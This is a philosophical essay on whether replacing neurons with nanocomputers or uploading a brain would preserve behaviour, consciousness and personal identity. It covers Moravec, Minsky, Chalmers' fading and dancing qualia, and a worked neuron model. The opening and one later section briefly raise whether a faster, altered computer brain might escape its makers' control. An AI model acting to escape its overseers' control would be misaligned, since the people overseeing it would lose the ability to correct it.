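# Replacing a Brain's Neurons with Tiny Computers: Whether the Mind Would Survive, and Whether a Designed Brain Would Outgrow Its Designers

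## The proposal to swap neurons for tiny computers

A human brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. Since about 1980, some thinkers have asked what would happen if engineers rebuilt a brain by replacing each neuron with a tiny computer. Optimists think the owner would notice nothing and would go on thinking and remembering in a brain that no longer wore out. Some critics answer that a mind depends on interactions between neurons that no program can capture, and others that a machine could run exactly the right program and still have no mind. Another concern is that a brain made of computers could in principle run faster than a living one, and that people could copy and alter it until it might surpass its makers and escape their control.

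The computers are hypothetical. They are usually called nanocomputers, which here means computers about the size of a cell or of a junction between cells.

### What a stand-in would have to do

A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when they add up in the right way, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The junctions where it affects other cells are called synapses. At most synapses, the pulse makes the neuron release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a tiny gap and makes the next cell more or less likely to send a pulse of its own. Synapses change with use, and much of what a person learns seems to be stored in those changes.

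The retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, illustrates what neurons can do together. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) describes its roughly 100 million light detectors, which feed cells that average the light over large and small patches. Other cells detect spots, lines and movement, and a million output cells send the results to the brain about ten times a second.

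A nanocomputer that replaced one neuron among living ones would need to detect the neurotransmitter arriving at each of that neuron's synapses, work out whether and when the neuron would have fired, and release the right chemical onto the next cells. It would also have to adjust itself with experience, or its owner would lose whatever that cell contributed to learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an imaginary device of this sort. Surgeons place it beside a failed neuron in a patient named Otto, with fine wires to the dead cell's synapses. When neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in a distant room, where a man works valves and switches according to a program. A radio signal then makes the device release neurotransmitter from tiny artificial sacs. The example shows that the computing can happen anywhere, but the device at the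 cell must still detect and release the chemicals that living neurons use to signal each other.

People have proposed two routes. Gradual replacement swaps a living brain's neurons for artificial parts a few at a time while the brain keeps working. Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, scans a brain and runs a model of it on a computer, in enough detail that the model behaves as the original would. In the version that the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* outlines, technicians slice a dead person's brain extremely thin, image the neurons with an electron microscope and build the simulation from the resulting map. The main engineering difference is that uploading never connects an artificial neuron to a living one, so the model can treat a neurotransmitter as a number. But in this version all the data has to come from a brain that has stopped working, whereas in gradual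 replacement an engineer can watch a cell at work and compare its replacement with it before taking the cell out.

### Pylyshyn's chips and Moravec's surgeon

The best-known early statement of gradual replacement comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), who used it in *The "Causal Power" of Machines* to make fun of the philosopher John Searle's position. Searle had argued that running a program cannot by itself give a machine understanding, and Pylyshyn took him to mean that understanding depends on what the brain is made of. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuit chips, each programmed to keep the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably go on speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it."

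Pylyshyn called this view "rather astonishing" and rejected it. He argued that whatever level of brain matter Searle picked, from cell assemblies down to elementary particles, someone could simulate that level in other material, and that no single brain cell refers to anything. The point about simulation is weaker than it sounds, since Searle denied that simulating a brain process is enough to produce its effects. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, also allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible, and said that nobody yet knew. He objected to the idea that running a program is enough to produce thought.

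Pylyshyn stipulated that the chips matched the cells, but Moravec tried to imagine how anyone would get them to match in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, from which he adapted *After Life*. The patient is awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the table, feeds it the same inputs as the tissue, and tunes it until its output almost perfectly matches the tissue's. The patient can then press a button that makes electrodes override the living layer with the simulated one, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, and repeats the process a fraction of a millimetre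 deeper, until the skull is empty.

In Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works through the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons, using tiny relays to switch between each clump and its simulation. No chip goes into the head, so this procedure is gradual uploading.

The button test is clever but not thorough, because it compares the tissue and the program only on the pulses that pass through while the surgeon is watching. A program could reproduce a minute of pulses correctly and still go wrong over a night's sleep or after a month of violin practice. Moravec also gives his surgeon a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" before the operation starts, which assumes that a large part of the problem is already solved.

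### Minsky's scheme

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, starts from the premise in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that almost everything a person learns is stored in networks of neurons and synapses. To replace a brain, one would therefore need to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it connects, and how each of those structures responds to the electric fields, hormones, neurotransmitters, nutrients and other chemicals active around it. Because there are trillions of synapses, Minsky calls this "no small requirement."

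Minsky then argues that a brain would not work in the first place if it depended on every minute detail of its parts. Living systems have generally evolved so that the behaviour of each one does not depend on most details of the smaller systems within it, a condition called scale separation. He concludes that a copyist needs to reproduce "just enough of the function of each part" to preserve its important effects on other parts.

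This is a fairly good argument that most details do not matter, but it does not help identify which ones do. Only measurement can show which details are "important", so laboratory evidence about what neurons exchange matters a great deal to the dispute. Also, a brain that can cope with variation in a detail may not cope with its absence. A brain that works well while some hormone rises and falls by a tenth may fail completely in a machine that leaves the hormone out.

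The computing power needed to replace a brain depends heavily on how coarse the copy can be. Moravec based his estimate on output, starting with the retina. Computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to match one result from one of the retina's output cells, so matching a million cells at ten results a second each would take a billion instructions a second. He multiplied that by 10,000 to account for the rest of the brain and got 10 trillion. But Minsky estimates that the brain has around a hundred trillion synapses. Updating each of them ten times a second would take a hundred times Moravec's figure, even with only one instruction per update.

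Minsky cites a review of experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which people never retained more than about two bits a second for any extended period. Twelve hours a day at that rate for 100 years gives roughly three billion bits, or about one bit for every 30,000 synapses. This might mean that many synapses are spare and that a copy of the brain could leave them out, but nobody knows which ones they are, and recall tests miss much of what a brain does.

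The last part of the scheme is construction. Ordinary manufacturing shapes materials in bulk; Minsky expected nanotechnology, which would place each atom exactly where the designer wants it, to yield computers as small as synapses. A million construction machines that each made a thousand parts a second would together make a billion parts a second. At that rate:

| What they build | Number of parts | Time |
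|---|---|---|
| Minsky's example of a brain-like machine | 1 trillion | about 17 minutes |
| One part for each synapse | 100 trillion | about 28 hours |
| A thousand parts for each synapse | 100,000 trillion | about 3 years |

Minsky gives only the trillion-part case, which he says would take minutes. The longer times would not have troubled him much, because he also imagined an assembly machine that copies itself once a week. Doubling weekly, one machine becomes a million in twenty weeks and a billion in thirty. A billion machines would cut the three years to 28 hours.

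The arithmetic leaves out the work of measuring the original brain. Minsky liked atomic construction partly because it would make truly identical parts, but a person's synapses are not identical, and by his own account a person's knowledge lies in how the network is arranged. A hundred trillion identical synapses would therefore not reproduce any particular person. To do so, a scanner would have to measure each of the original's synapses and set a new part to match, a billion times a second to keep up with a 28-hour build.

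### Four questions

If the replacement succeeded, we could ask whether the rebuilt brain would behave as the old one did, whether it would be conscious, whether it would be the same person, and whether its makers could control it. Writers on the subject often shift from one question to another, but answering one need not settle the others.

The functional organization of a system is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on functional organization and not on material. Two systems can show the same activity but have different functional organizations. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a thought experiment in which neurons are cut off from one another and a controller, connected to each by a filament, makes every one fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The neurons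 fire in the same pattern but no longer cause one another to fire.

Functionalists also disagree about how finely to describe the pattern. According to Scientific American's *Could a machine think?* (1990), the classical approach to artificial intelligence held that only the overall input-output function mattered, not how the brain computed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Andy Clark favors a much finer description, at about the level of a neural network. Neuron replacement also relies on a finer description.

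Behaviour is the easiest of the four to address. If every replacement affects its neighbours as the old neuron would have in all circumstances, it follows almost by logic alone that the whole brain will do what the old one would have done. It is not yet known whether any device can meet that condition.

Whether the new brain would be conscious is harder to settle, because it would say it was conscious either way. Minsky was impatient with this question. He thought that anyone who saw a machine switch flexibly between ways of thinking, as people do, would certainly take it to be conscious. He was probably right about what observers would believe, but that doesn't settle whether the machine would be conscious. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, points out that a device with perfect electrical signalling might still lack part of experience, if the brain's chemical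 events or electromagnetic fields are part of experience too. He expects a simulation's experiences to have a different texture, but he expects it to report no change, because its memories would replay in the new texture too. Functionalists expect no difference in experience where the organization is the same, and the philosopher David Chalmers used gradual replacement to argue for this view.

Moravec contrasts two positions on whether the person survives. According to body identity, a person is a particular lump of matter, so the operation kills the patient and leaves an impostor. According to pattern identity, which he favours, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly." The Oxford Uehiro Centre makes the standard objection to pattern identity, which is that if two copies were each identical to the original, they would be identical to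 each other, and then one could not die while the other lived on. Moravec answers that two running copies start as one person and become two as their experiences diverge. Replacing neurons in place seems to avoid the problem, since only one brain exists at any time, but it may only postpone it, because anyone who can read out the finished brain's programs can make a copy.

The builders' control over the copied brain depends partly on how they got its behaviour right. They might have understood how the brain's parts produce memory, motive and judgement, and so be able to predict the effects of a change. Or they might have measured each part's effects on its neighbours and adjusted the replacement until its effects matched. Minsky's scheme requires only the measuring, and in the same article he says that nobody yet knows what form knowledge takes in the brain. The builders could finish the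 copy without finding out, and so have a complete list of a mind's parts but be unable to explain why it wanted what it wanted. If neurons interact in ways that no program can reproduce, a nanocomputer could not replace a neuron. A device that reproduced those interactions physically still might, but its makers would have no program to read.

Minsky does not draw this conclusion. He disliked talk of "us" and "them" and thought of such machines as our "mind-children", Moravec's phrase. His warnings about control concern sudden wealth and things that can reproduce themselves. The inference is also limited, because people ride horses and employ one another without knowing what the neurons involved are doing. A faithful copy running at the original brain's speed should be about as governable as the person it came from.

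In Moravec's story, the surgeon could copy a brain layer by layer without understanding how the mind works, but anyone who wants to alter a mind and predict the result needs that understanding. Once transferred, the patient speeds up thought a thousandfold and soon faces crippling boredom, so one of the first alterations is to delay boredom's onset. Longer trains of thought then require more short-term memory, and long-term memory has to grow as well, because a month now holds about a century of experience. Moravec says these are only the first of many changes. Each one takes the mind further from the tissue the surgeon checked it against, which no longer exists. He notes that merging two people's memories would work only "if mind programs are adequately understood."

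## Thought experiments about replacing a brain piece by piece

A patient who had undergone Moravec's operation would say that everything felt normal whether or not any experience remained, so the patient's report can't show whether it did. Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by considering the patient partway through the operation. If the finished artificial brain had no experience, experience must have disappeared at some stage, and it is hard to describe that stage without attributing something very strange to the patient.

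Chalmers (1995) gave the idea its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Philosophers use "qualia" to mean what experiences are like for the person having them, such as the look of red or the feel of a headache.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers first defines exactly what it means for two systems to work the same way. He describes a functional organization as a set of parts, the possible states of each part, and rules for how each part's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the parts, with similar rules for the outputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states, so your sleeping twin is not your isomorph while you are awake. The grain is fine enough when it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons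 is probably fine enough for a brain.

His principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's. Some opponents think an isomorph made of the wrong material would have no experience at all, a possibility known as absent qualia. Others think it might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where you see red, a possibility known as inverted qualia.

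Opponents usually argue from outlandish examples. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to carry out the functions of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for 100 billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. Neither side finds the other's intuitions convincing, so Chalmers turned to gradual replacement to break the deadlock.

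He grants that an unconscious isomorph is logically possible, and argues only that it is very unlikely given the actual laws of nature. He also thinks that every theory of consciousness has to account for the half-replaced patient. Murray Shanahan, for example, has used the replacement thought experiment to argue against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to physical structure rather than to the program.

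### Fading qualia

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether. Chalmers calls it Robot, and supposes that silicon chips are the wrong material.
2. Then there is a series of cases leading from the person to Robot, each with one more neuron replaced, and all with the same functional organization.
3. The person is conscious and Robot is not, so somewhere along the series experience either stops abruptly or fades away.
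4. It is very unlikely to stop abruptly.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences and firmly believes that they are vivid, although nothing is wrong with his reasoning.
6. It is very unlikely that a conscious, rational being could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

The series begins with a single chip, which has transducers that convert between its digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals of neighbouring neurons. When surgeons replace one of those neurons as well, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without transducers between them. As the patch of silicon grows, chemical signalling remains only along its edge. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, also matter, Chalmers would replace them too.

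Chalmers rejects the possibility that experience would stop abruptly during the replacement, because a single neuron would then make the difference between rich experience and none. Any stopping point, whether at 50 percent or 25, would be arbitrary. A surgeon could also replace that neuron piece by piece and find a few molecules on which all experience depended, and Chalmers says no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

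Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, answers with the example of a vase hanging from a rope. Someone cuts the rope one fibre at a time, and little happens until one more cut makes the vase fall. Chalmers had anticipated cases of this kind. He says that a small cause can have a large effect, but that the effect still passes through intermediate values. If experience behaved like the vase, it might disappear entirely during the replacement of one neuron, but a surgeon who stopped partway through that replacement would still have a patient with faded experience. The example therefore makes such patients much rarer without ruling them out. It does weaken the complaint about arbitrariness, because every rope has a breaking point and nobody finds that mysterious.

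Chalmers also thought it close to absurd that swapping one neuron in and out could make experience turn on and off. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. People would not notice the gaps because they would not be conscious during them.

If experience does not stop abruptly, it must fade. Chalmers imagines his patient at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, among shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow. Joe, the same patient about halfway through the series of replacements, sees tepid pink where the original person saw bright red. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a slight twinge. Joe still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise, because his brain is organized exactly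 as the original was. If beliefs depend on how a brain functions, he also believes what he says.

Experience also fades in ordinary life, such as when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning fades with it, and she doesn't go on believing that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. People with blindness denial, or Anton syndrome, insist that they can see when they almost certainly cannot. Chalmers sets these cases aside because their reasoning is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

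The argument resembles the puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and can never say when it stops being a heap. Chalmers denies that his argument relies on this puzzle. He accepts that experience might fade by degrees until none is left. But he finds it incredible that a patient partway through the replacement could be sane and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.

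If the argument works, it applies to much more than chips. Chalmers accepts that surgeons could replace the neurons with tiny people who pass on the right signals, and that these people could gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one clerk did everything. If the marks on paper kept the same causal organization, the system would have experiences, although the clerk would not be the one having them. A reader who is more certain that a clerk with a filing system produces no headache than that Joe is impossible can reject this conclusion and infer that Joe is possible.

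### Searle's other outcomes

Searle told a similar story in his 1992 book, and Dennett (1993) quotes its three endings in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*. A patient is going blind, so doctors put silicon chips into her visual cortex. As her brain deteriorates, they add more until it is all chips. In one ending, her mental life carries on as before, which Searle thought logically possible but "empirically absurd". In another, her experience shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice telling the doctors that she sees a red object. In the third, her mind is unharmed but she slowly loses the power to act on it, until she is paralysed and the doctors give her up for dead while she is still fully conscious.

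Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that her experience is shrinking. If Searle were right, experience could fade without anyone being deluded about it.

Chalmers replies that nothing physical in the patient's brain could correspond to this knowledge or to her wish to cry out. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and that activity used to accompany thoughts such as "nice basketball game". The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle would hardly want to attribute her horror to them. She could have the knowledge and the wish only if her thoughts were independent of everything happening in her brain.

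That seems right, and it leaves Searle with a weaker point than his story suggests. Almond (2009), in *John Searle*, reports Searle saying that nobody can rule out a priori a machine that behaves exactly like a human being and has no mental life, though such a machine might be impossible in practice. Chalmers can accept this, because his argument was never about what is impossible a priori.

Dennett also pointed out that Searle assumed nobody was speaking when the patient's voice spoke without her. But by Searle's own account a silicon brain might be conscious, so the words might come from a new consciousness that has her memories and skills and answers to her name. The doctors could not tell this outcome from the one in which her mental life carried on. Dennett complained that Searle leaves no way to find out how many minds are present.

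### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where you see red. The patients between you and Robot might then see various purples, and none of them would be badly mistaken, since they would still have vivid experiences and tell shades apart as they claimed.

To deal with this, Chalmers imagines a series of brains with none of their neurons replaced, then 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, up to a brain made entirely of silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one of the ten steps must change the experience enough that a single person who had it on both sides of the step would notice. Suppose you are on one side of this step and someone called Bill is on the other. Your brains match except in one region, at most a tenth of the whole, where you have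 neurons and he has chips. You see red and he sees, say, blue.

Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's circuit and install it in your head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in step, and a switch determines which of them affects the rest of your brain. You look at an apple and see red. Someone flips the switch, which makes you the same as Bill in every respect that matters, so you see blue. Another flip brings the red back. You don't notice the changes, and you aren't even disposed to blink, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way.

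In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument. Joe, in the fading case, is out of touch with his experience, but in the dancing case a person stares straight at an apple and doesn't notice that the colour they experience has changed. The switch also works against absent qualia if it alternates vivid experience with faint. Chalmers has since changed his mind, and Mogensen cites a 2010 book in which Chalmers treats the fading argument as the stronger.

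It matters how much of the brain the switch controls. Chalmers says that if it swapped half the brain, one could reasonably suggest that each flip creates a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change. He thinks swapping 20 or 25 percent might avoid this objection. Smaller swaps require more steps, though, and a very slight inversion, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, could then happen through a series of unnoticeable changes. He is not much troubled by that, and adds that if colour depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could swap the whole area at once.

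Speed is a larger loophole for anyone interested in nanocomputers. A circuit that runs a thousand times faster than its neighbours cannot simply take over from one of them, so the switch cannot compare a living brain with a speeded-up one. Surgeons could slow the fast brain down before comparing the two, but the change of speed might itself alter experience. Chalmers can say only that it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else did. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether experience would stay the same for Moravec's patient, who speeds up thought a thousandfold.

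Aides raises a different difficulty. Brains may be partly random, in which case two circuits that began in the same state would drift apart. A brain switching rapidly between them might then receive a jumble of signals that neither could have produced alone, and the patient might notice something after all. But switching between two patches of living neurons would produce the same jumble, so noticing it would not show that silicon had changed the colours.

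Chalmers ends the argument with the worry that, if experience depends on the details of the material, your own experience of colour may be switching back and forth now. The molecules in living neurons change constantly, and there is no selection pressure to keep them steady as long as the neurons still do their jobs. An opponent can answer that experience requires living nerve tissue, whatever its exact molecules. Chalmers considers that an unprincipled place to draw the line, and his opponents have the same objection to where he draws it.

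### Trusting a half-replaced brain about itself

Both arguments depend on the claim that a conscious, rational being who is paying attention will be roughly right about its own experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, partly in joint work with David Udell, denies that Chalmers can apply this claim to Joe. People who already think a silicon brain would be conscious do not need the argument. It is meant for sceptics, who do not believe Robot when it says it is conscious. Joe is well on the way to becoming Robot, so sceptics have no obvious reason to think his introspection still works when they think Robot's does not.

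Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that the brain has a module for introspection, which detects what a person is experiencing by sending queries to other regions. Surgeons take the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst and replace it with chips built to answer each query with exactly the signal the neurons would have returned. The patient then sincerely reports a vivid thirst, whether or not the chips produce any. Real introspection is surely messier, but the difficulty arises whenever having an experience and judging that one has it are separate processes in the brain.

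The same point undermines Chalmers's claim that performing the dancing experiment for real would produce evidence "hard to seriously dispute." He also thinks there is no point in doing it, since everyone knows that the subject will report a constant red. But if both sides predict that report, it cannot favour either of them.

Chalmers does not rely on Joe's word. He thinks a world in which a conscious mind could be so mistaken would be very odd, with thought and experience barely connected. Schwitzgebel replies that the actual world is already somewhat like that. Some people say their visual experience is detailed out to the edges, and others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. If this is a real disagreement, as Schwitzgebel believes, then many ordinary people are badly wrong about what they experience. This gives his reply some support, but those disputes mostly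 concern the fringes of attention, whereas Joe is wrong about how much his headache hurts.

Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology, since his processes work exactly as the original person's did. According to Mogensen, Block objects in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning completely. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is intact assumes that health consists only in functional organization, which biological theorists do not accept. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair as far as it goes but would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument, given how bizarre Joe's condition is.

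Block and Schwitzgebel show that a person who rejects organizational invariance should already expect somebody like Joe, which makes it much less embarrassing to admit that Joe might exist. Neither shows that he could exist.

### Mogensen's answer from vagueness

Mogensen is willing to grant Chalmers's claim about introspection, but argues that the series need not contain anyone like Joe. He imagines a biological theory on which an experience simply is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, much as water is liquid H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As neurons are replaced, the pattern stays the same but the material changes, so it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity.

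He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that people can reasonably disagree about how much of a brain has to be nerve tissue, and that the reasonable rules require at least 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent. Here is the patient at the basketball game at five stages:

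| Nerve tissue left | Rules that still count it as a brain | Is the patient seeing bright red? | Is the patient seeing faded pink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 of 5 | Yes | No |
| 65% | 4 of 5 | Unsettled, but closer to yes | No |
| 45% | 2 of 5 | Unsettled | No |
| 35% | 1 of 5 | Unsettled, but closer to no | No |
| 10% | None | No | No |

Under each rule, the patient experiences either the full bright red or nothing at all, never a tepid pink, so he is never conscious but wrong about how vivid his experience is. Because the line falls in different places under different rules, there is no particular neuron whose removal definitely ended the experience. It gradually becomes less true that the patient sees red.

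However, each of these rules still draws a sharp line somewhere, so it remains true that *some* neuron makes the difference, even though nobody could truthfully say of any particular neuron that it was the one. Other philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can discover, so for them the abrupt stop is real. Mogensen argues that an abrupt stop need not be absurd. He imagines writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright in the last legible sentence. An experience could likewise stay at full brightness until whatever carries it became too degraded to carry anything, and then stop.

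The order in which the surgeons replace the neurons causes more trouble. Suppose they begin with all the neurons that handle vision. We would expect the patient to still hear the crowd and feel the headache, but to see nothing while insisting that he could see the game. He would be like Joe, but in a worse state. To avoid this, Mogensen needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the neurons that handle hearing produce experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern, so replacing the visual neurons unsettles the patient's hearing and sight together. Ordinary blindness from damage to the visual cortex is different because the overall pattern then lacks the visual information that the patient's pattern still contains.

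Chalmers cannot easily object to holism, since he accepts a version of it himself. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme rejects it, holding that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, without a brain-wide pattern. But the fading argument depends on people being generally right about their own experience, and Lamme's view gives a reason to doubt that they are, because a person may be unable to report such local activity. Mogensen allows that there may be a middle position between holism and Lamme's view.

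Many philosophers will find it harder to accept that there could be no fact about whether a patient is conscious. Chalmers, for one, thinks there must always be a fact. Mogensen replies that animals evolved from single cells in small steps, and that it is hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one. He also points out that nearly every physical theory of consciousness uses terms without sharp boundaries.

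Admirers who cared about the statue's likeness have lost nothing when the last of the bronze is gone. Functionalists think that experience is like the likeness, while biological theorists think that it is like the bronze. Mogensen set out only to show that biological theorists can describe the whole series without contradicting themselves or disparaging Joe. He has shown this, but it gives functionalists no reason to change their view.

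### If no chip can do a neuron's job

These thought experiments assume perfect chips. Chalmers says that if silicon could not duplicate what a neuron does, there could be no silicon isomorph of a brain, but his principle would be unaffected. The principle only describes what an isomorph would experience if one existed, and the philosopher Rosa Cao is among those who doubt that anybody could build one. The fading argument is therefore not evidence that nanocomputers could take over from neurons, because its second step assumes that they could.

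Chalmers thinks purely practical obstacles matter little. If a chip were too bulky to fit in the neuron's place, we would learn nothing about consciousness from that. He argues that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be strange if the principle held only for those.

Chalmers replies that the case of Searle's paralysed patient is irrelevant to the principle because her chips have failed to preserve the brain's organization. But his argument gives no guidance about near misses, and every real device would fall short in some way. A chip that matched its neuron on all but one occasion in a thousand would not give its owner an isomorphic brain, and the argument doesn't show whether the owner's experience would be slightly off or badly wrong.

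Once two neighbouring neurons are both chips, he also replaces the chemistry between them with a digital link. That link has to carry every influence between the two cells that affected what either of them did, including any that did not pass through a synapse.

### Whether the patient survives

The principle is about what kind of experiences an isomorph has. Two people can have exactly the same kind of experiences, so the principle leaves open whether the patient who wakes up is the same person as before the operation. A common view is that gradual replacement would preserve the patient, while destructively scanning the brain and building a new one would kill the patient and make a copy.

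Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two halves of this view are inconsistent. They assume that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy both work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They describe an intermediate case, instantaneous replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons settle beside the living ones, monitor them, and all take over at once when someone flips a master switch.

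They say that instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy differ only in distance. Even an artificial neuron installed in the brain sits some 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces. If a shift of that size preserves the person and a shift across the room does not, survival should turn into death at some distance, and any choice of cutoff would look arbitrary. The alternative is that survival declines gradually with distance, but it is hard to say what it would mean for somebody to be 30 percent the old person and 70 percent a new one. They also add up the shifts over all the neurons and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres. That sum proves nothing, since carrying a thousand books across a room does not move the library several kilometres.

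Wiley and Koene argue that slow and instantaneous replacement differ only in rate. Even to finish in 100 days, surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second around the clock, and to finish in one day they would need to replace a million a second. At one neuron a second, the job would take about 2,700 years. Again, there is no sensible place for a cutoff between speeds that preserve the person and speeds that don't. Wiley and Koene add that if survival did depend on speed, that dependence would leave no trace in the finished brain, so it is simpler not to believe in it. They conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they favour the view that both do. Like Moravec, they treat a person as a pattern, closer to the text of a book than to one printed copy. If the original brain survives, they give both successors equal claims to being the original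 person.

Wiley and Koene report some opposing views. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that an uploaded person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reasonably reply that each neuron's work makes a similar jump in gradual replacement. Others say that only the gradual procedure keeps the stream of consciousness going, which Wiley and Koene call pure speculation when the finished brains are identical.

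I think the best argument against these thought experiments is that even if we grant that the finished brains are identical, that doesn't settle the matter.

A ship whose crew replaces its planks over decades at sea usually counts as the same ship, but a replica built from its drawings does not, even if it matches plank for plank. If people persist in the way ships do, then whether a person survives the replacement of their neurons depends on how the new brain came about as well as what it is like. Examining the finished brain would not show whether it was replaced gradually or built as a copy, just as examining the replica ship would not show that it was a replica, so one would need records of how each was made.

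Slow and instantaneous replacement differ in more than speed. In a 100-day operation, a chip installed on the tenth day spends the next ninety affecting the remaining living neurons and adjusting to them. If a master switch makes the whole change at once, no artificial neuron ever affects a living one. Human bodies replace most of their matter slowly and nobody counts that as dying, so there is at least some precedent for surviving gradual replacement, but none for surviving the switch. Even Chalmers, who is not biased against silicon, allows that swapping half a brain at once might create a new person.

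The lack of a sharp cutoff is also weak evidence. Wiley and Koene deny that they are repeating the puzzle of the heap, because everyone agrees that the two ends differ in that puzzle, while people dispute whether they differ here. But the missing cutoff cannot settle that dispute, since children differ from adults even though no particular day separates childhood from adulthood.

Someone who prefers the slow operation for these reasons still has to explain why history should matter so much to a patient whose memories, character and plans would continue either way. The slow operation may not be safe either. The new consciousness that Dennett raised as a problem for Searle could take over during a gradual replacement as easily as during a sudden one, and it would be just as sure that it had survived.

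## Whether a program can describe what neurons do to one another

Moravec and Chalmers both assumed that a chip could do whatever the neuron it replaced would have done. For that, someone would have to write a program that calculates the neuron's output from the signals it receives. Some critics say that no such program can exist. Their objection is easier to understand after looking at a program for a very simple neuron.

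### A neuron in one equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is among the simplest models that neuroscientists use. It has one changing quantity, V, which is how far the voltage across the cell's outer membrane has risen above its resting level, in millivolts (mV). Incoming signals push V up, and charge leaks away through the membrane:

τ dV/dt = D − V

D is the drive, the level at which V would settle if the input stayed constant and the neuron never fired. The time constant τ sets how quickly V approaches D. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero.

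Suppose the time constant is 20 milliseconds (ms), the drive is a steady 20 mV, and the threshold is 15 mV above rest. If the neuron starts at rest, the exact solution is V = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)), where V is in millivolts above rest and t is in milliseconds. V reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) has fallen to a quarter, at t = 20 ln 4, or 27.7 ms.

A real neuron's input changes constantly, so there is usually no simple formula for V, and a computer calculates it in small steps. At each step, the program works out how fast V is rising, assumes that rate will hold until the next step, and adds the resulting increase to V. With 5 ms steps, V goes 0, 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67, 15.25, and the model fires at 25 ms. It fires early because the true rise slows continuously, while the program updates the rate only once per step.

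| Length of step | Steps needed | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 5 | 25 ms |
| 1 ms | 28 | 28 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 277 | 27.7 ms |
| Exact solution | – | 27.7 ms |

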